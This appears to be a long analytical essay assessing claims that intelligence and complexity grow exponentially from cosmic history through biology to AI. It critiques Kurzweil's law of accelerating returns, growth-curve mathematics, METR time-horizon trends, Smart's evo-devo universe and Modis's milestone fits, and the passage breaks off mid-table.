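# Whether intelligence grows exponentially from physics through biology to machines

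## What is claimed and how growth curves differ

Several writers on the far future hold that the history of the universe has a direction. Matter gave rise to life, life to brains, and brains to culture and machines, and on this view each stage handled information better and changed faster than the one before. Artificial intelligence would then be the latest step in a very old trend, and the trend's past might help forecast its future. The idea, popularly summarized as "intelligence grows exponentially", draws on cosmology, evolutionary biology, economic history and computer engineering.

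### The six epochs

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its best-known form in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He divides history into six epochs and names what carries the information in each. In the first, physics and chemistry, the structure of atoms and molecules holds the information. Carbon matters most here because it bonds in four directions, which allows complicated molecules. In the second epoch, biology, DNA holds the information. In the third, brains, the information is in the pattern of activity and connections among nerve cells, so an animal can learn within its lifetime. In the fourth, technology, the information is in the designs of hardware and software.

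The other two epochs are forecasts. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with the technology it has made. Kurzweil expects this epoch to begin with the technological singularity, a period before the middle of this century when change becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises the matter and energy of the universe for computation.

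Kurzweil connects the epochs through a process he calls indirection, in which each stage uses the information-processing methods of the one before to build the next. Evolution working through DNA produced brains, and brains (with the help of an opposable thumb) produced tools. He adds that this process speeds up exponentially because each stage supplies better tools to its successor, and he calls this the law of accelerating returns. However, the observed part of the scheme consists of only four stages and the three transitions between them, all known from one planet.

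### Three claims in one

The scheme contains three claims: the stages form a sequence, the pace rises by a regular law, and machines come next. Any one of them could be true with the other two false, though readers tend to accept or reject them together.

Genes came before brains, and brains before computers, but this undisputed order implies nothing about speed. *Fundamental Complexity Measures of Life* (2012) puts the complexity of the lifeless early Earth at about 1,000 bits, that of the first bacteria at 4 million and that of humans at 600 million. On these figures, complexity grew by a factor of 4,000 in roughly 100 million years, then by a factor of 150 in roughly 4 billion. It doubled about every 8 million years before bacteria and about every 550 million years after them, so the pace fell. The figures are crude (one base pair of DNA counts as one bit, and the 100 million years depends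 on how early life began), but they show that the stages could arrive in order without the pace steadily rising.

Some writers, such as the futurist John Smart, defend a bolder version of the sequence claim, that complex systems anywhere tend to pass through the same stages. The philosopher Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, treats it as an open question whether similar circumstances would produce similar new forms of organisation or different ones. The order of events on Earth cannot settle this question.

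The pace of growth can rise regularly without a sequence of carriers from genes to brains to machines. Sandberg reviews a model by the economist Michael Kremer that includes only people and technology. In it, more people produce more ideas, which improve technology. Better technology feeds more people, so population growth accelerates.

The classic argument that machines come next is I. J. Good's from 1965, and it makes no use of history. Good, a mathematician, reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. Machines could even overtake people without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a case in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a low start. The moment when machines overtake people surprises observers only because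 they are poor at telling apart levels of intelligence below their own. Conversely, the stages and their acceleration could both be real, but the process could now be close to its ceiling, with humans as the last stage.

In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky separated three schools of thought about the singularity and observed that their modest versions support one another while their strong versions conflict. If technology follows a curve smooth enough to predict the dates of advances decades ahead, then the arrival of minds faster and smarter than ours should not change the curve. That is hard to believe if those minds take over the research. So a forecaster who trusts the curve until such machines arrive has some reason to distrust it afterwards.

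### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

The second claim, the one about pace, is mathematical, and whether it holds depends on which curve one has in mind.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal span of time. Its size at time t is x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T), where x₀ is the starting size and T is the constant doubling time. A savings account with a fixed interest rate grows this way.

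In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The simplest case is x(t) = C / (s − t), where C is a constant and s is the singularity date. As t approaches s, the denominator approaches zero, so x(t) grows without limit.

Logistic growth is nearly exponential at first, then levels off at a ceiling K in an S-shaped curve. Its formula is x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/T)), where T is roughly the doubling time while x is far below K.

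Here are the three side by side, all starting from 1:

| Year | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 10 years | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hyperbolic, with singularity date at year 100 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | infinite |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 100 | 1 | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 72.1 | 91.2 |

The hyperbola grows slowly for most of the century. Its first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12.5, and so on. These times add up to exactly 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit within the century. The hyperbola overtakes the exponential only about five weeks before the singularity date.

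The curves differ in how the rate of growth depends on size. When a quantity doubles, its yearly gain doubles on an exponential curve and quadruples on the hyperbola in the table. On a logistic curve, the gain depends on the size multiplied by the remaining distance to the ceiling, so it peaks halfway to the ceiling and then shrinks. Sandberg gives a general law that covers the first two curves, in which the rate of growth is proportional to the quantity x raised to some power φ. Growth is exponential when φ equals 1, and x reaches infinity at a finite date if φ is even slightly greater than 1.

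No real quantity becomes infinite, and Kurzweil expects growth rates to stay finite, though "extraordinarily large". His faster-than-exponential curve is the double exponential, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. A simple example is the sequence 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, in which each number is the square of the one before. Its doubling times shrink too, but roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The sum of that series grows without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity in a finite time. The computer scientist Ed Felten makes the same distinction in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He writes that a literal singularity requires the doubling time to fall to zero, which does not happen in ordinary faster-than-exponential growth. Felten also thought that almost nothing in nature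 or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied under the post that human population had once grown at 0.001 percent a year, then at 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. Those rates correspond to doubling times of about 69,000, 6,900, 690 and 69 years.

A hyperbola can still be useful if read carefully. Sandberg thinks the curve may fit well for a long time and then stop applying, in which case the singularity date marks roughly when something else must take over.

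### What the curves look like on logarithmic plots

Most of the evidence for acceleration consists of straight lines on logarithmic plots, and what such a line means depends on the axes.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. If the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows ordinary years, an exponential is a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. A logistic curve starts as the same straight line and then levels off. A hyperbola bends upward, getting steeper until it is vertical at the singularity date.

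The exponential is a straight line on this plot, so it has no "knee of the curve", Kurzweil's phrase for the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. A bend appears on ordinary axes because of the choice of scale, and it moves when the scale changes. The exponential in the table seems to take off somewhere after year 60, but if the plot stops at year 60, it seems to take off around year 30.

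If both axes are logarithmic and the horizontal one shows the years left before some end date, each step to the right divides the years left by ten. The hyperbola is now the straight line, because a tenth of the time left means ten times the size. An exponential climbs steeply on the left and flattens on the right, and a logistic curve flattens even sooner. With a doubling time of 10 years, the exponential doubles 90 times between 1,000 and 100 years before the end date, 9 times between 100 and 10, and less than once between 10 and 1.

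Kurzweil's most famous chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots the time from each great event to the next against how long ago the event happened. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall near a straight line. Two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. In both cases the gap is about half the time from the earlier event to the present. This pattern is characteristic of a hyperbola, in which events crowd together without limit as an end date approaches. Here the end date is just the moment from which the chart counts backwards. Kurzweil says that order and complexity grow exponentially in these charts, but if the pace of events had grown exponentially, the points would not lie on a straight line.

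Logistic growth causes a different difficulty, because its early part gives almost no hint of the ceiling. The logistic curve in the table reaches 3.88 in year 20 (before rounding). If its ceiling were 1,000 instead of 100, it would reach 3.99. The tenfold higher ceiling changes the year-20 value by less than 3 percent, which is well within the error of most historical measurements. The research group METR, which tests what AI systems can do, declines to fit a logistic curve to its own results partly for this reason. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when a curve is fitted to the early part alone, small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

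### Why no single exponential fits

Published measurements rule out a single exponential, with one doubling time, running from the first cells to present-day AI. *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) estimates that the complexity of genomes doubled about every 376 million years. METR (2026) reports that the time horizon of leading AI systems doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, that it completes with 50 percent probability. The doubling time for genomes is more than 600 million times the doubling time for AI systems.

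Neither rate fits the period the other describes. At one doubling every 376 million years, growth over the last million years, which include the whole history of our species, would have been about 0.2 percent. At one doubling every seven months, a century holds 171 doublings, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the Earth. Kurzweil's figures have the same problem. He says that the rate of major technical change is "right now doubling every decade". Had it always done so, the rate a thousand years ago would have been about 10³⁰ times lower than today, and all the change from the Big Bang until then, including the origin of life, brains and farming, would add up to less than a second's worth at today's rate.

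The claim about pace must therefore mean either a single curve that grows faster than any exponential, such as a hyperbola or a double exponential, or a chain of exponentials, each with its own doubling time, in which a new carrier of information brings a faster rate. Sharov and Gordon's doubling times read naturally as a chain: 756 million years for bacteria, 376 million for the main trend, about 20 years for what they call human functional complexity, and 18 months for computers.

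A chain of exponentials whose links keep getting shorter and steeper closely follows a hyperbola, so the two are hard to tell apart on coarse data, but their forecasts differ greatly. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a date set by the curve itself. In a chain, growth continues at the present rate until a new link begins, and the slope of the present link gives no clue to when that will be.

### What the measurements measure

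Another problem with the phrase "intelligence grows exponentially" is that no unit of intelligence applies to atoms, genes, brains and machines alike. Researchers have therefore measured stand-ins: the gaps between milestone events, the energy flowing through each gram of a system, the rarity of arrangements that perform a given function, the length of working DNA, the size of brains, population and economic output, computations per dollar, and the difficulty of the tasks AI systems complete.

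Each stand-in requires a judgement about what to count. Some single-celled organisms have far more DNA than humans do, so Sharov and Gordon counted only functional, non-repeating DNA. Kurzweil compares the growth of brains with the growth of computer capacity, but concedes that both are only "enabling factors" of intelligence.

The choice of scale can determine the shape of a growth curve. If a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. Both descriptions are correct, and without an agreed unit of intelligence, there is no reason to prefer one over the other.

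AI systems, which researchers can test directly, show the same problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. A time horizon that doubles at a steady rate therefore need not mean steady progress in ability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* instead combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, and METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it had in May 2026.

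Doubling times can be compared fairly well even without a common unit of ability. Base pairs of DNA and minutes of expert work measure different things, but both doubling times are in years. Changing the scale usually alters a doubling time only modestly. If ability grows as the square of genome length, for example, it doubles every 188 million years, which is half the doubling time of genome length itself. To match the pace of AI systems, ability would have to grow as genome length raised to a power of more than 600 million.

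## Theories of why each stage should outpace the last

Each new carrier of information seems to change faster than the last, with doubling times falling from hundreds of millions of years for genomes to months for AI systems. Most writers who believe in this trend attribute it to some form of feedback, in which each stage supplies tools that shorten the work of making the next. Kurzweil put this argument into equations, and others have reached similar arguments from cosmology, evolutionary biology and machine learning.

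### How the law of accelerating returns works

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and applies one law to both. The law starts from positive feedback, in which the methods produced by one stage are used to create the next. DNA kept a record of earlier experiments, so later organisms could build on them. The Cambrian explosion, a little over 500 million years ago, established the main animal body plans, and evolution could then develop organs such as the brain quickly. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and now use computers to design new ones.

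This feedback increases what Kurzweil (2004) calls order. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* defines order as how well information fits a purpose, which for organisms is survival. Doubling the length of a recording of radiation from space adds data but no order. Order also differs from complexity, because a simple scientific theory can have more order than the complicated one it replaces. The definition is sensible, but it supplies no unit. Another of Kurzweil's example purposes is profit on the stock market, and nobody knows how much order measured by survival equals a given amount measured by profit.

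Success then attracts resources. As computing gets cheaper, people spend more on it, and some of that money goes into improving it further. Kurzweil argues that this turns exponential growth into double exponential growth.

Finally, each method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve, and when it levels off a new paradigm starts an S-curve of its own. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until smaller ones could no longer hold a vacuum. By then transistors had a market in portable radios. Kurzweil thinks a replacement is usually ready in time, because research money moves towards it while the old method is slowing down.

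That explanation suits industries with investors. Natural selection favours traits that help an organism now, so bacteria did not set resources aside to develop the complex cell. In biology, then, the argument doesn't guarantee that a new paradigm will arrive soon after the old one stalls, and a stall could last a billion years.

Kurzweil also considers the objection that growth always exhausts its resources, as when rabbits multiply in a new habitat until food runs short. He replies that an evolutionary process draws on its own accumulated order and the variety of its surroundings, both of which are "relatively unbounded". He grants that matter and energy set limits, but expects those limits to become important only after this century.

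### Kurzweil's equations

For computers, Kurzweil gives the argument in mathematical form. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power:

V = C₁ · W

W = C₂ · ∫ V dt

Here C₁ and C₂ are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W, so the yearly gain in knowledge is proportional to the knowledge already there. The solution is an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of 0.69/(C₁C₂). (There must be some knowledge to begin with. If W starts at zero, it stays there.)

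Kurzweil says that the rate of progress rises exponentially. On an exponential curve, the yearly gain grows exponentially, but the doubling time stays constant. His version of the feedback between knowledge and tools therefore explains why the gains get bigger, but not why each doubling should take less time than the last.

To get faster doublings, Kurzweil adds spending, N, and assumes that it grows exponentially on its own. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V, so dW/dt = C₁C₂ · N · W. The growth rate is proportional to N, and since N rises exponentially, W follows a double exponential. Kurzweil makes a slip in solving this equation. His printed solution simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², whose growth rate rises only linearly. The slip matters little, because the equation itself yields a double exponential, as does the formula he fits to his data on computers.

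A more serious difficulty is that all the acceleration comes from growth in N, the spending on computers, which Kurzweil assumes rather than derives. If that spending levels off, the model falls back to a fixed doubling time. Spending on computers can outgrow the economy only until it makes up most of the economy.

There is another route to acceleration in the same essay. Kurzweil calls V = C₁ · W a conservative assumption, because innovations multiply each other's effects. A better circuit and a better processor design each raise computing power by some factor, and the factors multiply. Suppose, then, that every m units of knowledge double computing power, so that V = A · 2^(W/m), where A is a constant. With knowledge still accumulating in proportion to V, a little algebra gives

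dV/dt = (0.69 · C₂/m) · V²

This is the simplest hyperbola, and it reaches infinity at a finite date even without any contribution from spending. Kurzweil expects growth rates to stay finite, so he can't hold that this version applies for long either. His verbal argument fits either a fixed doubling time or a literal singularity, depending on how one translates "builds on" into mathematics.

### The exponent that decides the outcome

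A single equation covers both possibilities and a third that Kurzweil doesn't consider. Let W now stand for accumulated capability of any kind, and write

dW/dt = k · W^(1+e)

where k is a positive constant. The number e measures how strongly capability feeds back on its own growth rate. (It is Sandberg's exponent φ minus one, and has nothing to do with the base of natural logarithms.) Each doubling of W takes 2^(−e) times as long as the doubling before it.

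When e is zero, growth is exponential. When e is anything else, starting from W₀ at time zero, the solution is

W(t) = W₀ · (1 − e · k · W₀^e · t)^(−1/e)

If e is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/(e · k · W₀^e), and W becomes infinite. If e is negative, the bracket grows and W rises as a power of time, which is slower than any exponential in the long run.

Here are three cases that all start from W = 1 and a growth rate of 10 percent a year, so that k = 0.1:

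| Year | 0 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = −0.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.80 | 4 | 36 |
| e = 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 6.69 | 7.39 | 22,026 |
| e = 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 400 | infinite | no value |

With e = 0.5, the formula is 1/(1 − 0.05t)². The first doubling takes 5.9 years, the second takes 4.1, and all the doublings together take 20 years. With e = −0.5, the formula is (1 + 0.05t)², and the first two doublings take 8.3 and 11.7 years. With e = 0, each doubling takes 6.9 years.

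The sign of e depends on two opposing effects: better tools speed up the search for improvements, but the easy improvements tend to be found first. Suppose that doubling capability doubles the speed of the search, while the next doubling needs four times as much searching. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the last, so W grows in a straight line, which is the case e = −1. Progress slows in this way even though every stage builds on the one before and has better tools, as Kurzweil describes.

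The fact that new methods replace worn-out ones doesn't determine the sign of e either. Suppose each paradigm raises capability tenfold before it levels off. If each lasts 20 years, the successive S-curves add up to an exponential. If the first lasts 20 years and each later one lasts half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 40 years. If each lasts twice as long as the one before, growth slows permanently. Kurzweil's argument requires new paradigms to arrive at equal or shrinking intervals, but the S-curves don't determine when they arrive.

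So the theory depends on the sign of e, which only measurement can settle. The sign is hard to measure when e is small. At e = 0.01, each doubling is only 0.7 percent shorter than the last, and in the example above the infinite value would come in year 1,000 instead of year 20. Over a few doublings, nobody could tell this curve from an exponential, or from a curve with e = −0.01, which never becomes infinite. Capability has no natural unit, but replacing W by its square or cube changes only the size of e, not its sign. Replacing W by its logarithm, however, can change the sign.

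### A universe that develops like an organism

In *Evo Devo Universe?*, John Smart (2009) distinguishes two kinds of change in living things: evolution, which is inventive and unpredictable and leads in many directions, and development, which is conservative and leads to a predictable result, as when an embryo grows into an adult of its species. Smart proposes that the universe does both at once. The details of life on any planet would be a matter of chance, but the order in which its leading forms of information processing appear would be largely fixed.

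Smart also proposes that the leading systems become denser and get more computation out of each unit of matter and energy. In the full chapter, which appeared in NASA's *Cosmos and Culture*, he calls this "STEM compression", after space, time, energy and matter. He expects it to end in a computing system that resembles a black hole, and to do so "very soon in cosmologic time".

Greater density can make a device faster because its signals have less distance to travel. Kurzweil uses this to explain why smaller transistors made faster chips. But this only explains how fast a device runs once it exists, and how long the next kind of device takes to appear is a separate question.

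An organism develops predictably because natural selection shaped its genes over generations of reproduction. For the analogy to hold, the universe would need something similar. Smart draws on an idea from the physicist Lee Smolin. As *Smithsonian Magazine* describes it, black holes might produce new universes that inherit their parents' physics with small differences, so universes could evolve by a form of natural selection. Nobody has observed another universe. Smart himself writes that models of this family "proceed more from ignorance and assumption than from knowledge", and he calls his framework a speculative philosophy to distinguish it from the established field of biology whose name it borrows.

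Even in Smart's account, complexity advanced ever more slowly through the first half of the universe's history and accelerated only in the second, roughly the last six billion years. Anyone proposing a law that every stage outpaces the last would have to account for that early slowdown. In a 2021 essay for the website Centauri Dreams, Smart called accelerating change an especially obvious developmental process but added that there is still no science of it.

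One reader of that essay objected that Western civilization took more than a thousand years to recover from the fall of Rome. Smart replied that Rome's particular institutions fell while the wider human network lost little, and that any developing system alternates between phases of experiment and consolidation. The reply may be right about Rome, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a setback of any length could count as one of these phases.

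*The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (Vidal, 2009) collects papers from a conference that grew out of Vidal's work with Smart, along with commentaries and replies. In one paper, Börje Ekstig argues that complexity has grown at an accelerating pace through both biological and cultural evolution. Two other papers, and the exchanges that followed them, give reasons to doubt that a developing universe must keep speeding up.

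The biologist Stanley Salthe takes the comparison with organisms further than Smart does. In his scheme, storms, animals and ecosystems all pass from immaturity through maturity to senescence. A young system grows fast and has a high flow of energy per gram, but as it ages it becomes inflexible and its energy flow falls below what it needs. Salthe suspects that anything that doesn't go through this sequence isn't a complete material system. If he is right, rapid growth is a sign that a system is young, and extrapolating from it will overestimate later growth.

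Salthe also denies that anything totally new appears along the way. He argues that each level makes definite what was vaguely present before. The philosopher Horace Fairlamb objected that even gradual change can produce real novelty in the long run. Salthe answered that new levels stabilise arrangements that had occurred fleetingly from the start, and that they open up no more possibilities than they close off. His view is nearly the reverse of Kurzweil's, in which each stage enlarges what the next can do. Gertrudis Van de Vijver, another philosopher, asked from what standpoint anyone could judge that something is totally new. Salthe replied only that he meant to supplement mainstream science, which left her question unanswered.

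John Stewart, an Australian theorist of evolution, argues for a different trend, towards cooperation on larger scales and greater "evolvability", the capacity to discover useful adaptations. Groups gain from working together, but a member who cheats by taking without giving gains more. A controlling part can prevent this by restraining cheats and rewarding contributors, as DNA does in a body and government does in a society. Greater evolvability should speed up evolution, but Stewart expects the trend to wander and stall, because a larger organisation is worthwhile only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

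Vidal doubted that the trend could continue among the stars, where a message takes 4.2 years to reach even the nearest one beyond the Sun. Stewart replied that coordination always runs more slowly in the larger unit than inside its members, and that this never stopped larger units from evolving. His reply weakens the case for any general law of acceleration, because it implies that a new level can succeed while being slower than its parts. Franc Rottiers raised a broader doubt, that the trajectory Stewart claims to have discovered is one perspective among several. Stewart answered that theories of evolution are maps coloured by culture, but that evolution determines what survives whatever people think of it. This supports the reality of evolution, which was hardly in dispute, more than it supports his particular account of its trajectory.

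### Major transitions in how life stores information

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave a more disciplined list of stages, describing eight major transitions in evolution. Molecules that copied themselves gathered inside compartments. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, so they were copied together. RNA had both stored information and done chemical work, but DNA took over the storage and proteins took over the chemical work. Simple cells became complex ones, asexual populations became sexual ones, and single cells became animals, plants and fungi. Some solitary animals formed colonies with sterile castes. Lastly, primate societies became human societies with language, which lets people pass on information without any change in their genes.

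The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas summarises their scheme in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* Three features mark a transition. First, units that could once reproduce alone now reproduce only as parts of a whole. Second, the parts divide the labour. Third, new ways of storing and transmitting information appear, and selection begins to act on them.

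Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's scheme does not require progress. They saw no theoretical reason for lineages to become more complex over time, and they knew that most do not. Old forms usually survive alongside new ones. Bacteria persisted after complex cells arose, and most insects never formed colonies.

Agüera y Arcas argues that the acceleration is real and not just an effect of our limited knowledge of the distant past. On his account, living things survive by modelling their surroundings and predicting what will happen. Those that predict better also learn better, and part of what they learn is how to learn. Better learners combine more readily into larger units that learn better still, so the transitions come faster. He credits the core of the idea to the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin, who described "metasystem transitions" in the 1970s.

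He then extends the list past language to farming, cities, the union of people with heat engines in the Industrial Revolution, electricity and, most recently, AI. He compares the electrical grid and the telegraph to the first nervous systems. He writes that until the 2020s, all complex modelling took place in human brains, while machines stored data and ran fixed programs. He expects the complex predictors outside human heads to outnumber people soon, and says they can run orders of magnitude faster than nervous systems.

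AI fits two of the three features well and the third, so far, only partly. People and machines plainly divide labour, and a trained model is a new way of storing and passing on what people know. The loss of independent reproduction is harder to show. Agüera y Arcas offers a thought experiment in which a nuclear explosion in space destroys the electronics of the United States. In 1924, when half of American households had no electricity, the country would have coped, but in 2024 supply chains would have failed and mass death would have followed. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people who live without such systems, would hardly have noticed. The example shows dependence on electronics in general, most of which has nothing to do with AI, and the Pirahã show that human beings can still reproduce without any of it. AI systems, however, do need people and factories to make more of them.

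The choice of later entries also weakens the claim of acceleration. The original list stops at language. Agüera y Arcas chose the later entries from about the last 12,000 years, a period we know in far more detail. Even a process with a constant pace would seem to speed up if a historian counted smaller changes in recent times than in earlier ones.

### Cosmic history as one dynamical system

*The Universe Learning Itself* (Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues, 2025) is the most comprehensive recent version of the story, though it makes no forecast. It retells everything from the Big Bang to AI in the language of dynamical systems. In this branch of mathematics, a "flow" is the rule that moves a system from one condition to the next, and an "attractor" is a set of conditions that many different starting points lead to. In this account, flows towards attractors include matter falling together into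 galaxies, natural selection moving populations towards fitter genes, and training moving a neural network's settings towards fewer errors.

From life onwards, the flows also learn. Singh and colleagues treat learning as a process that samples data from its surroundings, compresses it into an internal structure, and uses that structure to predict or control what comes next. Evolution does this with genes, brains with connections between nerve cells, culture with theories and institutions, and AI with the parameters of a model. Singh and colleagues see a progression towards more efficient, flexible and abstract learning. They describe their aim as conceptual and say they do not claim predictive power across all scales.

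They also write down a general form of the feedback that Kurzweil has in mind. Let z be the state of a society and its technology, and θ its rules, such as institutions, laws and computer code. Then

dz/dt = F(z, θ) and dθ/dt = G(z, θ)

In Singh and colleagues' model, the rules and the society change each other, which is a fair description of tools that make better tools. But the model leaves F and G unspecified, and depending on the choice the system can explode, grow steadily, oscillate or come to rest, so recursion alone doesn't determine the sign of e.

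According to Singh and colleagues, new levels often add variables that change more slowly. Nerve cells fire quickly, while the connections between them change slowly and reshape what the firing can do. Individuals pick up habits faster than groups change their norms. They also leave open whether AI was bound to appear. They suggest that many paths may lead to systems that learn and plan, but that the path through DNA, one lineage of primates and semiconductor physics depended on accidents.

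The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave a shorter sequence in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He named four great stages of the universe: dust and stars, planets, life, and now designed entities. He considers the last step important because living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people build AI and can therefore change it on purpose. Deliberate redesign could well be faster than blind variation, but Sutton's sequence doesn't specify how fast each stage progresses.

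### Whether making the next stage possible makes it faster

Kurzweil and Agüera y Arcas both infer that each stage is faster than the last because each made the next possible. This inference fails in general, because one stage can make the next possible without speeding it up. Stars made the carbon and oxygen in living cells, and life as we know it could not exist without them. But no search for living chemistry takes place in stars, and making carbon doesn't shorten that search.

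Sutton's sequence offers a simple test of whether each stage arrives faster than the last. The first stars formed within a few hundred million years of the Big Bang. The Earth followed about 9 billion years later, life probably within another billion, and designed entities roughly 4 billion years after that. The waiting time therefore rose, fell and rose again. Planets formed around other stars long before the Earth, so the 9 billion years apply only to our own line of descent. The crude genome figures in *Fundamental Complexity Measures of Life* also suggest that progress did not steadily accelerate, since complexity doubled far more slowly after the first bacteria than before them.

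The inference works only if a stage's products help in the search for the next stage, and that help outweighs the growing difficulty of the search. Genes that control copying and mutation meet the first condition, as do brains that learn, writing, and computers that design chips, but galaxies and planets don't. Kurzweil's feedback can therefore apply only from life onwards, and even there the second condition has to be checked against evidence case by case.

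The speed of a stage also can't be inferred from the speed of its carrier's basic cycle. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, while a human generation lasts about 25 years, or some 650,000 times as long. Measured in generations, evolution slowed down enormously from bacteria to people. Yet in many respects people change their behaviour faster than bacteria change their genes, because a person can learn something in an afternoon and teach it to a neighbour the same evening. Teaching gave people a second channel of inheritance, and a theory based only on genetic inheritance would have predicted a slowdown.

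Even a well-measured e applies only to the process that produced the data. Chip designers' experience with better design software can show whether tools outpace difficulty in chip design, but not whether they did so in the evolution from single cells to animals. It is also weak evidence about research done by machines, because there the searcher improves along with the tools.

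## Lists of milestones and the curves fitted to them

The simplest way to measure whether each stage came faster than the last is to date the great events of the past and see whether the gaps between them shrink. The American historian Henry Adams tried this in 1909, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. He supposed that the length of each phase of thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the previous one. The mechanical phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the electrical phase after it should last about 17 years and the next one about 4. Thought would then reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000, the limit would move to 2025. The Russian social scientist Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, cites both dates and thinks this was the first attempt to calculate a singularity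 date from human history.

The phase lengths in Adams's rule depend on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electrical phase would last 5 years instead of 17. If the calculation is done in years, every phase would last more than a year, because repeated square roots of a number above 1 stay above 1. Nothing in the rule ends the sequence after the third phase, either.

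Later writers measured the shrinking intervals instead of prescribing them. The best-known example is Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which appears in several versions in his book. Korotayev could find no source for the dates in one version, but another uses a list that the physicist Theodore Modis published in 2002. Much of the later mathematics relies on that list.

### How Modis turned lists into a curve

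In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that he combined fifteen timelines, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and got 302 entries. He sorted these into time buckets that get longer the further back they lie. Wherever entries bunched together, he took the peak of the bunch as one "canonical" milestone. This gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, both dated 1995.

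Modis acknowledges these weaknesses in the timelines. Only twelve of them were independent. Boyer's list had no dates, so Modis supplied them. Another timeline consisted of Modis's own guesses, and one source was an assignment that a biology professor had put online for his class.

To get from dates to a curve, Modis defines the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all the canonical milestones are equally important. If I is their common importance and Δt the time to the next milestone, the change (or complexity) that a milestone adds is

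ΔC = I / Δt

The value of I starts at 1. The industrial revolution, which he dates to 1777, adds 1/123 because modern physics, the car and the aeroplane followed 123 years later. Those add 1/50 because nuclear energy, the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure followed 50 years later.

On this definition, nobody can tell how much complexity an event added until the next milestone arrives. Modis's curve also depends on the assumption that all milestones are equally important, including the Internet and the appearance of complex cells. If the importance I and the gap Δt both halve with each milestone, ΔC stays the same instead of growing.

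Modis plotted ΔC against the number of the milestone, from 1 to 28, instead of the year, and fitted two curves. One was an exponential, in which ΔC grows by a factor of about 2.1 from each milestone to the next. The other was a bell-shaped curve (the slope of a logistic curve) that starts out like the exponential, then peaks and falls. The bell fitted slightly better, but Modis calls this a weak argument and puts more weight on the forecasts. The exponential implied milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change within another year. The bell implied milestones in 2033, 2078 and 2146.

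This exponential reaches infinity because its horizontal axis counts milestones instead of years. Each gap between milestones is 2.1 times shorter than the last, so the curve is a hyperbola when plotted against time.

### The 2025 revision

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the exercise for human history alone, starting with the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago. He collected 128 events and grouped them into 14 clusters. The newest is AI, which he dates to 2023 and ranks with the Internet, the transistor and the printing press. This time the fitted bell curve peaks between the Internet and AI. It puts the next milestone in 2050 or 2052, depending on whether he uses all 128 events or only the 56 "major" ones, those that appear at least twice in his sources.

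Modis concludes that complexity is about to decline, but his dates contain no decline. These are the gaps between his last seven milestones:

| From | To | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | Renaissance | 796 |
| Renaissance | Industrial revolution | 311 |
| Industrial revolution | Modern physics | 127 |
| Modern physics | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 55 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | Internet | 44 |
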